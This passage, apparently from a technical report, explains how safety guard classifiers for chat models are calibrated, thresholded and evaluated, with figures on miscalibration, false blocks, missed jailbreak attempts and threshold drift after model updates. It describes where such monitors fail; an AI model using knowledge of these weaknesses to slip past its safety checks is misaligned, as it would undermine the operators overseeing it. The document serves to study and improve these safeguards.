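The cost rule assumes that a message with a score of 0.01 has a 1% chance of being harmful. But many guards are overconfident, meaning their scores are closer to 0 or 1 than their accuracy justifies. Suppose a guard's logits are three times too large, and it gives a message a score of 0.001, which is a logit of −6.9. The correct logit is −2.3, so the message has a 9% chance of being harmful, yet a system with a threshold of 0.01 would pass it. To block at a true probability of 1%, the operator would have to set the threshold on the guard's raw scores to about one in a million.

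A guard can also be calibrated on its test data and miscalibrated on live traffic, because harm is usually much rarer there. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) describe LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how likely a text would be if it were harmful and how likely if it were harmless. The logarithm of the ratio between these likelihoods serves as the logit. By Bayes' rule,

odds of harm = likelihood ratio × π / (1 − π)

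The sigmoid of this logit is the probability of harm only if π is 0.5. A score of 0.5 means a likelihood ratio of 1, so if 1% of messages are harmful, a message with that score has a 1% chance of being harmful, not 50%. An operator who considers missed harm 99 times as bad as a false block should then set the threshold at 0.5, because harmless messages are 99 times as common as harmful ones. Lek and colleagues use 0.5 in their tests because developers often don't know the true share of harmful messages.

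Researchers usually measure miscalibration with expected calibration error, or ECE. They group a guard's verdicts by confidence, which is the probability the guard gives the label it chose. ECE is the average gap between each group's mean confidence and its share of correct verdicts, weighted by group size. Suppose a guard has an average confidence of 98% on 800 messages and gets 88% right. On another 200, its average confidence is 70% and it gets 65% right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5, or 9 percentage points.

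Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the ECE of nine openly available guards on 12 public datasets. The guards' averages ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard on prompts, and from 11.4% to 28.0% on replies. The researchers consider an ECE above 10% poor. On one set of prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%.

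The same guard's calibration varied widely between datasets. Llama Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Calibration also depended on which chat model had written the replies. On one set of replies to attempts to evade safeguards, Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% for replies written by Llama 2 and 49.4% for those written by Solar. Replacing the chat model can therefore change how likely a reply with a given score is to be harmful.

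Some of the miscalibration comes from the guards' reactions to single words. Llama Guard gave a blank message a 75.5% probability of being safe, but gave the word "unsafe" only 18.2%. One version of another guard, Aegis, gave even a blank message only a 29.4% probability of being safe.

### Repairing the scores

The usual repair, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a number T that the developer fits on labelled examples:

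calibrated score = σ(z / T)

A temperature T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5 without changing their order. No score crosses 0.5, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same decisions as before, but one with a threshold of 0.01 may decide differently.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. The developer scores a blank message, divides each label's probability for a real message by its probability for the blank one, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a blank message gets 0.7 for "unsafe", a real message that also gets 0.7 ends up at 0.5. Batch calibration makes a similar correction using each label's average probability over many real messages instead of its probability for a blank one.

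Liu and colleagues tried all three. The table shows average ECE for four of their guards.

| Guard and task | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |
| MD-Judge, replies | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% | 14.6% |

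Temperature scaling was the safest choice, but it lowered a guard's average calibration error on prompts by at most 2.2 points. On replies, it lowered the error for eight of the nine guards, by up to 3.3 points. Contextual calibration improved most guards slightly on prompts but made several much worse on replies.

Hu later got better results with temperature scaling, which cut the ECE of six general-purpose chat models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so the invented guard above, with logits three times too large, is near the low end. The improvement over the 2024 study is probably due in part to the fitting data. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, while Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on one small dataset and applied it to all the others. An operator who uses a temperature fitted on a public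 dataset will probably get a result closer to that of Liu and colleagues.

Newer guards' scores are also better calibrated to begin with. In tests by Lek and colleagues, LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for ResponseGuard, which checks text and images without reasoning first, and 1.5% after temperature scaling. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that training guards to be robust to rewording calibrated them at least as well as temperature scaling did.

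A low ECE does not make a guard accurate. OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five chat models that Hu ranked, but it missed more than half of the harmful items. An average can also hide errors that all go in one direction. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, because it flagged nearly everything. Temperature scaling can't correct this bias, because it pulls both high and low scores towards the middle. Adding a constant to every logit or moving the threshold can correct it.

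Neither repair helps if harmful and harmless messages have the same extreme scores, a problem especially for guards that reason before giving a verdict. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3 as a guard and compared its verdicts with and without reasoning. With reasoning and a threshold of 0.5, the guard caught 76.9% of harmful messages but flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. When the researchers raised the threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of harmless messages, it caught only 13.8% of harmful ones. Without reasoning, it caught 40.0% at the same limit.

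The reasoning tended to strengthen the guard's mistakes. In one case, the probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. Such a message scores as high as a harmful one, so a threshold high enough to pass it would also pass many harmful messages. Na found the same problem in a guard for text and images, where 99.8% of scores were 0 or 1. Chegini and colleagues found that combining the scores from both modes kept most of the advantages of each.

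### Methods used in practice

Many developers leave the threshold at 0.5, which can make a good guard perform poorly. Lek and colleagues tested ShieldGemma 2B, a small guard, on a public set of replies. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.91, so it ranked harmful replies well above harmless ones. But its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was only 0.26, probably because few harmful replies scored above 0.5. A lower threshold would have caught many more of them.

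A common alternative is to limit the share of harmless messages that the classifier may block. The developer scores a large sample of harmless messages and sets the threshold so that only that share scores at or above it. With a limit of 0.1% and 10,000 messages, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. This method doesn't require calibrated scores or harmful examples.

Cunningham and colleagues set their guards to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This is a flag rate rather than a false-positive rate, because WildChat may contain some harmful requests. Since every guard had the same refusal rate, the researchers could fairly compare how many attacks each one stopped. The first stage of their cascade escalates cases rather than refusing them, so they chose its threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

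A developer who has examples of harmful inputs can combine a limit on false positives with a measure of accuracy. *Gate AI* (2026), which describes a security detector for language models, picks the threshold with the highest F1 among those that flag at most 1% of harmless inputs. Operators say people start to ignore or bypass the detector above roughly that rate.

Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates.

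| Error rate | Weight |
|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary traffic | 50 |
| Missed attacks | 5 |
| False alarms on hard negatives | 2 |

The weights make one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic count as much as ten points of missed attacks. Hard negatives, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened, have the lowest weight because the researchers consider occasional false alarms on them acceptable.

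The weights apply to error rates, not to single messages, so they favour convenience over security less than they seem to. If 1 message in 1,000 is an attack, then in a million messages, one percentage point of false alarms is 9,990 false blocks, and ten points of missed attacks is 100 attacks. The weights treat these as equally bad, which makes one missed attack about 100 times as bad as one false block. If only 1 message in 10,000 is an attack, the ratio is about 1,000.

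The weight on hard negatives affects how the researchers rank their methods on test data, but it doesn't affect the thresholds. They choose thresholds on separate validation data, which contain only ordinary traffic and short attacks.

An earlier version of the rule gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. Under that version, one probe design flagged 0.11% of short ordinary prompts instead of 0.5%, but missed 17.6% of short attacks instead of 11.4%. The researchers judged the miss rate too high and raised the weight. They also tried hard limits on the false-positive rate, but found them confusing because the results jumped whenever a rate crossed the limit.

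Setting a separate threshold for each category lets a developer account for differences in the harm done by errors, such as wrongly blocking a medical question or a sexual joke. But false blocks add up across categories. If each of Mistral's eleven categories flagged 0.1% of harmless messages, the system could block as many as 1.1% of them, or fewer if some messages were flagged in several categories.

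Mistral set its default thresholds to the values that performed best on its internal test set. It recommends that developers with a specific aim, such as fewer false blocks, use the raw scores and choose their own thresholds. To do this, developers need their own labelled messages.

Choosing between Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes is simpler, because the operator doesn't have to examine any scores. The modes differ in how they treat the "Controversial" class, and the operator can also give that class its own response, like the fallback in the cost example.

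Guards without such a class can treat their least confident verdicts the same way. When Na removed the half of cases on which ResponseGuard was least confident, as if referring them to a person or a larger model, the error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% on the remaining cases. The benefit depends on whether the guard is less confident when it is wrong. In Hu's tests, referring half of the items cut the error rate of the chat model Gemma-2-9B from 17.3% to 8.4%, but OLMo still got 24.7% of its remaining items wrong.

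### How much data a strict budget needs

A guard that blocks none of 3,000 harmless test messages may still have a false-positive rate of up to about 0.1%. If the true rate is f, the probability of seeing no false blocks in n independent harmless messages is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a guard wrongly blocks a fraction f of harmless messages, the chance that it blocks none of n harmless test messages is (1 − f)ⁿ. With f at 0.1% and n at 3,000, that chance is about 0.05. A guard with a true rate above 0.1% would therefore finish the test with no false blocks less than 5% of the time, which is the usual standard for ruling a rate out. In general, a test with no false blocks supports an upper bound of about 3/n, so a bound of 0.01% takes 30,000 messages.

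Each false block in the test raises the number of messages needed.

| False blocks in the test | Harmless messages needed for an upper bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 3 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

Thresholds set from a budget are uncertain for the same reason: they depend on the few harmless messages with the highest scores. If a developer uses the tenth-highest of 10,000 scores as the threshold, the true false-positive rate is likely to be between about 0.05% and 0.17%. The uncertainty is much greater with smaller samples. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screen for AI agents that design genetic sequences, had 362 harmless test items. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate therefore depended on roughly four of them, and *BioFirewall* calls it unstable. With the fourth-highest score as the threshold, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3%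 to 2.4%.

These calculations assume that the messages are independent. Three thousand messages from 100 conversations provide much less evidence than 3,000 from different users, because one person's messages tend to share a subject and style. An operator who wants the same assurance for each of ten languages needs 3,000 harmless messages in each.

The same arithmetic applies to missed harm, but harmful messages are harder to find. If a classifier catches all 300 harmful messages in a test, developers can put an upper bound of about 1% on its false-negative rate. But if 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, they would have to read about 300,000 random messages to collect those 300. They therefore tend to measure missed harm on examples written for the purpose, which may not resemble what users send.

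### Why a threshold drifts

The false-positive rate at a given threshold depends on who uses the product. At its chosen threshold, the main probe that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 6.7% of short, harmless cybersecurity questions. If such questions made up 1% of otherwise ordinary traffic, the overall false-positive rate would be 0.76%. If the product became popular with security professionals and the share rose to 20%, the rate would rise to 1.9%, even with the same guard, the same threshold and no increase in harmful requests.

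Anthropic's refusal rates, by contrast, were lower in production than on WildChat, according to Cunningham and colleagues. At their thresholds, two of its systems each refused 0.1% of WildChat, but one refused 0.073% of production traffic and the other 0.038%. Because these production rates differ, an operator can't use one correction to convert WildChat rates into production rates for all guards.

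*Gate AI* checks for this problem by finding the threshold that each source of test data would need to give the same false-positive rate. If these thresholds are close together, one setting can serve all the sources. Otherwise, it will block too much from some or too little from others.

Scores can also shift with the user's language. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied three openly available chat models in 23 languages. They used prompts in ten widely used languages to derive a harmfulness score from the models' activations, much as a probe does. In languages with little text online, such as Swahili and Burmese, the score still separated harmful from harmless prompts, but harmful prompts scored lower. A threshold set on English would therefore tend to miss more harmful prompts in Swahili. One or two labelled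 examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the new language were often enough to find a better threshold.

An update to the chat model can shift the scores of a probe that reads its activations, even if the users stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying models without changing the probes or thresholds. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

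The probes' ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones barely changed. The area under the ROC curve moved by at most 0.0058 in the comparisons where the rate had doubled or halved. The rate can change without affecting the ranking if an update shifts every score equally. Suppose the logits of harmless messages are normally distributed with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 0.65 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 2.6 to every logit, harmful and harmless alike, the ranking stays the same, but the threshold now flags 15% of harmless messages. The real updates also changed the spread of the scores.

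A developer who checks only the ranking after an update will therefore miss most of these failures. In the first phase of Shire and Kim's experiments, checking the ranking detected about 2% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. Estimating the new rate from stored harmless prompts detected 92%. Resetting the threshold on such prompts brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without any new labels. Updates to the guard can cause the same problem, and Mistral warns developers that when it improves its model, they may have to recalibrate rules based on the model's scores.

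Resetting the threshold on stored prompts corrects only for changes in the model. If the users have changed, the operator needs a fresh sample of their messages and someone to confirm which are harmless.

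## What error rates do guards show on test sets?

Most published error rates for guards come from public test sets of messages labelled harmful or harmless. A tester runs the guard on every message and compares its decisions with the labels. The same guard can block 5% of the harmless messages in one set and 38% in another, so an error rate means little without the name of the test set.

### What the sets contain

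*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,166 opening messages that people typed into a public demonstration of the chat model Vicuna. Four of the researchers labelled the messages, with two reading each one and discussing any disagreement. They labelled 7.1% of the set as toxic.

To save work, Lin and colleagues did not read messages that an existing toxicity classifier scored below about 0.04, and counted them all as harmless. In a trial, this shortcut missed one of 48 toxic messages. The unread messages make up close to half of the set. Lin and colleagues left them out of their own tests, but testing on the whole set gives a lower false-positive rate, because these messages are easy for a guard to recognize as harmless. If a guard flags none of them, its false-positive rate on the harmless messages that people did read is about twice its overall rate.

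Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, used language models to generate WildGuardMix's test set of 1,725 prompts with replies. Some prompts are direct requests, and others are disguised in ways the researchers had found in real chats. Three people labelled each prompt, and the majority decided. Their agreement on whether prompts were harmful was only 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people. The researchers then ran GPT-4 on the set and rechecked the labels it disagreed with. Any correction moved a label towards GPT-4's verdict, so GPT-4's scores on this set are probably slightly too high.

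NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 also mixes harmful and harmless prompts. The error rates that Islam and colleagues report for their guard ARBITER imply that about 54% of the test prompts in Aegis 2.0 are harmful, compared with about 44% in WildGuardMix.

XSTest and OR-Bench test whether a guard blocks hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts with words that often appear in harmful requests, such as "kill" in a question about a computer process. It also contains 200 harmful prompts for contrast, which make up 44% of the set. OR-Bench is larger, and the tests described below use only its harmless prompts.

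In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the PolyGuard test set from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law, education and social media. They used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules from the documents, then instructed language models with little safety training to write messages that break each rule. They also instructed a model to make each message harmless with as few changes as possible. About half of the set is therefore harmful, and each label comes from the instruction used to produce the message.

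### One guard on three sets

Islam and colleagues trained three versions of ARBITER from the same base model, each on the training data from a different dataset, and tested every version on all three datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | Aegis 2.0 | 86.0% | 13.5% | 87.1 |
| Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | 84.5% | 12.3% | 84.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | 77.9% | 3.0% | 71.9 |
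| WildGuardMix | Aegis 2.0 | 92.2% | 38.5% | 81.9 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 86.3% | 6.2% | 88.9 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 87.9% | 5.2% | 68.8 |
| ToxicChat | Aegis 2.0 | 73.9% | 12.6% | 80.1 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 63.7% | 6.7% | 73.9 |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 90.3% | 2.3% | 82.2 |

The version trained on WildGuardMix flagged 6% of the harmless prompts in WildGuardMix and 38% of those in Aegis 2.0. Some of the increase probably comes from Aegis 2.0's prompts being harder to classify, since even the version trained on Aegis 2.0 flagged 13.5% of its harmless prompts. The rest may arise because WildGuardMix's labelling policy treats some kinds of prompt as harmful that Aegis 2.0 counts as harmless.

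Recall changed just as much. The version trained on ToxicChat missed 10% of the harmful messages in ToxicChat and 36% of those in WildGuardMix. Fewer than 2% of ToxicChat's messages are attempts to trick the chatbot, so this version had few examples of disguised requests to learn from.

On each test set, the version trained on matching data had the highest F1, by roughly 5 to 10 points. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026), in *GuardEval*, combined several public datasets into a new one and trained a guard on it. Their guard had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of 83 on the new dataset, while OpenAI's moderation service scored 64 and Llama Guard scored 61. A similar advantage may explain part of this gap, because only their guard was trained on the dataset's own labels.

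### Why F1 can mislead

The version of ARBITER trained on WildGuardMix made fewer errors of both kinds on ToxicChat than on WildGuardMix itself. Its recall was higher and its false-positive rate was lower, yet its F1 fell from 88.9 to 68.8. The reason is that only 7% of ToxicChat is harmful. On the usual scale of 0 to 100,

F1 = 100 × 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false blocks + missed harm)

Here "caught" is the number of harmful messages that the guard flags. The formula contains no term for harmless messages that the guard correctly passes. It can also be written in terms of recall r, the false-positive rate f and the share of harmful messages π:

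F1 = 100 × 2πr / (π(1 + r) + (1 − π)f)

When harm is rare, π is small and 1 − π is close to 1, so false blocks dominate the denominator. If ToxicChat had the same share of harmful messages as WildGuardMix, and the guard's error rates on ToxicChat didn't change, its F1 on ToxicChat would be 90.

Two guards with the same F1 can have very different error rates. Suppose a test set has 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages. Guard A catches 350 of the harmful messages and blocks 25 of the harmless ones, so its F1 is 100 × 700 / (700 + 25 + 150), or 80. Guard B catches 450 harmful messages and blocks 175 harmless ones, so its F1 is 100 × 900 / (900 + 175 + 50), also 80.

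| Guard (invented figures) | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 if 50% are harmful | F1 if 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5% | 80 | 21 |
| B | 90% | 35% | 80 | 5 |

Of every 100,000 messages on a service where 1% are harmful, guard A would block 4,950 harmless ones and guard B would block 34,650. You can't tell from the test result of 80 that the guards differ this much, or how few of either guard's blocks would be correct. In Islam and colleagues' results for Aegis 2.0, two versions of ARBITER have similar F1 scores, 80.1 and 81.9, but one blocks 12.6% of harmless prompts and the other blocks 38.5%.

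A guard that flags every message gets a surprisingly high F1 score, because its recall is 100% and its precision equals the share of harmful messages in the test set.

| Test set | Share harmful | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 7% | 13 |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 61 |
| XSTest | 44% | 62 |
| PolyGuard | About 50% | 67 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 54% | 70 |

An F1 of 70 is therefore a good result on ToxicChat and a poor one on Aegis 2.0. F1 is even harder to interpret on sets that consist mostly of attacks. Islam and colleagues also compared ARBITER with another guard, AprielGuard, on WildJailbreak. Their figures imply that about 90% of the prompts in that set are harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 95. ARBITER had an F1 of 98 and a false-positive rate of 8%, while AprielGuard had an F1 of 96 and a false-positive rate of 31%.

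Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* also uses F1 as its headline measure. It compares guards from companies including Meta, Google, IBM and OpenAI. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which produces several of the guards, but states that it did the analysis independently. It ran every guard on 1,699 prompts from WildGuardMix, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest, and ranked the guards by their average F1 across the three sets. Because each set has equal weight, one XSTest prompt affects the ranking about as much as 11 ToxicChat messages.

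Artificial Analysis also plots recall against specificity, because F1 does not show which kind of error a guard makes. Specificity is the share of harmless messages that a guard passes (100% minus the false-positive rate). Some guards caught more harmful prompts than others but also blocked more harmless ones, so the firm names no single best guard. It recommends high recall for uses such as clinical tools and child safety, and high specificity for consumer chat and creative tools.

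### How difficulty changes false blocks

Llama Guard 3 rarely blocks ordinary requests by mistake. In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran it on 1,805 harmless prompts, and it rejected 33, or 1.8%: 11 of 805 from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, and 22 of 1,000 from OR-Bench. They ran the guard on encrypted text, but this hardly affects the result, because the encrypted versions of the guards they tested gave the same verdicts as the ordinary versions in 99.7% of cases.

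Llama Guard 3 also passed between 3% and 39% of the prompts in five sets of single-message attempts to get round a chat model's safeguards. Another detector in the same study, JBShield, rejected only one of the 1,805 harmless prompts, but passed 95% of the prompts in the largest of those five sets. A guard that seldom flags anything will have a low false-positive rate, so that rate, like F1, needs to be read alongside recall.

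Other guards make many more mistakes on hard negatives. *Nemotron Content Safety*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, gives test results for a guard made by NVIDIA. The guard scored an F1 of 89 on WildGuardMix, the same as the version of ARBITER trained on that set. However, it blocked 26% of harmless prompts on XSTest, compared with 4.8% for ARBITER, and 67% on OR-Bench. The OR-Bench figure is not directly comparable with Llama Guard 3's 2.2%, because the two tests may have used different selections of prompts, but it shows that a guard with a good F1 on a mixed set can still do badly on hard negatives.

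Islam and colleagues also report precision and recall on XSTest for two versions of Llama Guard, and we can use these figures to calculate the false-positive rates.

| Guard, on XSTest | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 80.0% | 3.2% | 87.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) | 77.5% | 6.8% | 83.3 |
| ARBITER, trained on WildGuardMix | 97.0% | 4.8% | 95.6 |

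The newer and larger Llama Guard did slightly worse on both measures. But XSTest is too small to rank these three guards by false blocks. ARBITER wrongly blocked 12 of 250 prompts (4.8%), so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 8%. The NVIDIA guard's 26% is much too far above ARBITER's rate to be due to chance.

XSTest's prompts are hard because of their vocabulary, but a message can also be hard because judging it takes expert knowledge. Sharma and colleagues tested their 2025 classifiers, built to block chemical-weapons information, on chemistry questions from two public exams for AI models. All of these questions count as harmless. The classifiers flagged 1.50% of the questions from MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, which has graduate-level questions written by experts.

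Sharma and colleagues suggest that the classifiers did not understand chemistry well enough to tell advanced questions from dangerous ones. As evidence, they report that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions than smaller ones set to the same level of protection against attacks. If the explanation is right, guards should flag fewer GPQA questions as developers build them from more capable models, so the 2025 figure probably overstates the problem for newer guards.

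Few people ask a chatbot GPQA questions, so the researchers also selected 1,000 conversations about chemistry from WildChat. The chat model refused 3.6% of these by itself, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. The rate for everyday chemistry questions was closer to the MMLU rate than to the GPQA rate, but still more than twice the MMLU rate.

### Rules from particular fields

Most general test sets cover subjects such as violence, hate speech and crime. Kang and colleagues used PolyGuard to test 19 guards on field-specific rules, and found that a guard could do well in one field and fail in another. Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 84 on cybersecurity but only 5 on rules from the European Union's AI Act. IBM's three-billion-parameter Granite Guardian scored 90 on finance and 64 on code generation. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none of the harmful finance messages.

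Across all 19 guards, average precision on social media was 70% and average recall was 48%. Kang and colleagues read this as a conservative bias, in which guards avoid false blocks but miss more harm. Another explanation is that many of the rules fall outside the guards' policies. On rules taken from Instagram, for example, average F1 was 72 for hate speech, which most guards cover, but 27 for misrepresenting one's identity. If a guard's policy doesn't mention false identities, lowering its threshold for hate speech won't make it block them.

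The finance messages are also unusually hard to recognise as harmful, because the researchers had a model rewrite each harmful request so that it appeared to serve a good purpose and contained no openly harmful wording. A guard's recall may be lower on these messages than on undisguised requests.

The share of harmful messages in a test set affects F1 too. If half the messages are harmful, a guard that flags every message scores about 67. Only six of the 19 guards beat that score on the rules for messaging and posting platforms. The other 13 may still be worth running if they catch, for example, a third of the harm with few false blocks, but F1 cannot show whether they do.

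Kang and colleagues may also have drawn the wrong conclusion about model size from F1. They report that the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the eight-billion-parameter version, at 48.5 to 42.3, and conclude that smaller guards are not always worse. But the small version's F1 and recall were between 43 and 54 in every field, and flagging messages by coin toss would score about 50 on both. The larger version had an F1 of 82 on cybersecurity, but its average was lower because it flagged so little in fields such as code generation and human resources.

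### What these sets cannot measure

Almost all of these results come from single messages. Artificial Analysis left the assistant's reply empty, even for guards that can judge the prompt and reply together, so its results cover only input checks. PolyGuard includes some conversations, but ToxicChat contains only the first message of each chat. The rates above therefore don't apply directly to later messages in a long chat, where earlier messages can change what a request means.

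The labels in each test set also follow one policy on what counts as harmful. Islam and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 of 61 on ToxicChat and 12 on WildGuardMix, even though WildGuardMix has a larger share of harmful messages, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. The low score is probably due to WildGuardMix counting misinformation and copyright violations as harmful, since OpenAI's service has no category for either. An operator who doesn't want to block those subjects would have no reason to avoid the service because of that score.

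The same problem affects comparisons between guards. Artificial Analysis wrote a policy for the guards that accept one, and it permits a romantic scene between consenting adults. The standard prompt for one of NVIDIA's guards lists sexual content and profanity as unsafe. Artificial Analysis scored both kinds of guard against the same labels, so part of each score depends on how closely the guard's policy matches those labels.

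A guard may also have trained on data similar to the test. Mozilla.ai warns of this for the NVIDIA guard's result on Aegis. Artificial Analysis tested WildGuard on WildGuardMix's test prompts, although Rao and colleagues had trained it on other prompts from the same collection. Rao and colleagues also had GPT-4 write some of WildGuardMix's harmless training prompts to imitate XSTest's ten kinds of misleading prompt, such as questions with double meanings or about historical events. Islam and colleagues nevertheless treat XSTest as unfamiliar material for the version of ARBITER trained on WildGuardMix. ARBITER's false-positive rate of 4.8% may therefore be lower than it would be on misleading prompts of a kind it had never seen.

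Developers also use public test sets to choose thresholds. Sharma and colleagues chose theirs to stop as many attacks as possible while adding at most 5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on OR-Bench and staying within limits on WildChat. A low false-positive rate on OR-Bench would therefore partly reflect the limit they set, and an independent check would need harmless messages not used to choose the threshold.

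## How often do guards block and miss on live traffic?

Between 7% and 54% of the messages in each public test set are harmful. On a general chat service, any one kind of harm may appear in only a few messages in ten thousand. When harm is that rare, most of the messages a guard flags can be harmless, even if its false-positive rate is low.

### When harm is rare

Suppose a guard has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, and checks a million messages.

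| Share of messages that are harmful | Harmful messages | Caught | Missed | False blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 950 | 98% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 8% |

The guard is equally good in every row, and the number of false blocks barely changes. Precision falls because there is less harm to catch. With base rate π, recall r and false-positive rate f,

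precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When π is small, the ratio of correct flags to false ones is close to πr / f. Improving recall therefore raises precision only slightly. In the middle row, catching all 500 harmful messages would raise precision from 31% to 33%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 82%.

The two lower base rates match real estimates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The suicide figure for users leaves out implicit signs, so neither suicide figure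 can be calculated from the other. A flag on such a message need not lead to a block. OpenAI trains its models to answer these users and direct them to crisis helplines, so a false flag does less harm than a refusal.

Shares this small are hard to measure, because the detector's own mistakes can outnumber the cases. In the middle row of the table, the guard flags about 1,450 messages, nearly three times the number that are harmful. An operator who knew both error rates could correct for this:

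π = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

With a flag rate of 0.145%, the formula gives the true share, 0.05%. But if the operator believed f was 0.12% instead of 0.1%, the formula would give 0.028%, little more than half of that. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, and that it may revise them.

### What the production figures count

Anthropic has published two well-known figures for its weapons classifiers on live traffic, 0.38% and 0.05%. The first comes from Sharma and colleagues, who ran a chemical-weapons guard on 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations. The guard raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points above the chat model's own rate. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points.

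The second comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who ran their final system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. In shadow mode, a guard scores live traffic but its decisions don't affect users. The system flagged 0.05% of queries.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the two figures directly, which suggests a nearly eightfold improvement. Yet their comparison of systems lists the previous generation's refusal rate as 0.073%, not 0.38%. They don't explain the gap, but the two rates describe different guards and use different units.

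| | 0.38% | 0.073% |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Conversations | Queries |
| Traffic | 5,000 sampled conversations | First week after deployment |
| Subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Limit on WildChat when setting thresholds | At most 0.5 points more refusals on multi-turn queries, and at most 5% on single-turn ones | 0.1% refused |

The thresholds behind the 0.073% figure were set to allow fewer false blocks. The same guard also usually has a higher rate per conversation than per query.

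The fairer comparison is the drop from 0.073% to 0.05%, a reduction of about a third. Two intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's clearest advantage over them is that it needs far less computation.

These are all flag rates or refusal rates, not false-positive rates. Each of the hypothetical guards below flags 500 messages in a million, or 0.05%.

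| Guard | Harmful messages | Caught | Missed | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 450 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 500 | 50 | 450 | 450 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 1 | 491 |

Guard A is excellent and guard B is nearly useless, but both would have the same flag rate. Guard C has the same recall as guard A, but nearly all of its flags are false because so little of its traffic is harmful. Anthropic's weapons classifiers probably resemble guard C in that respect, since few people ask a chatbot for help with nerve agents.

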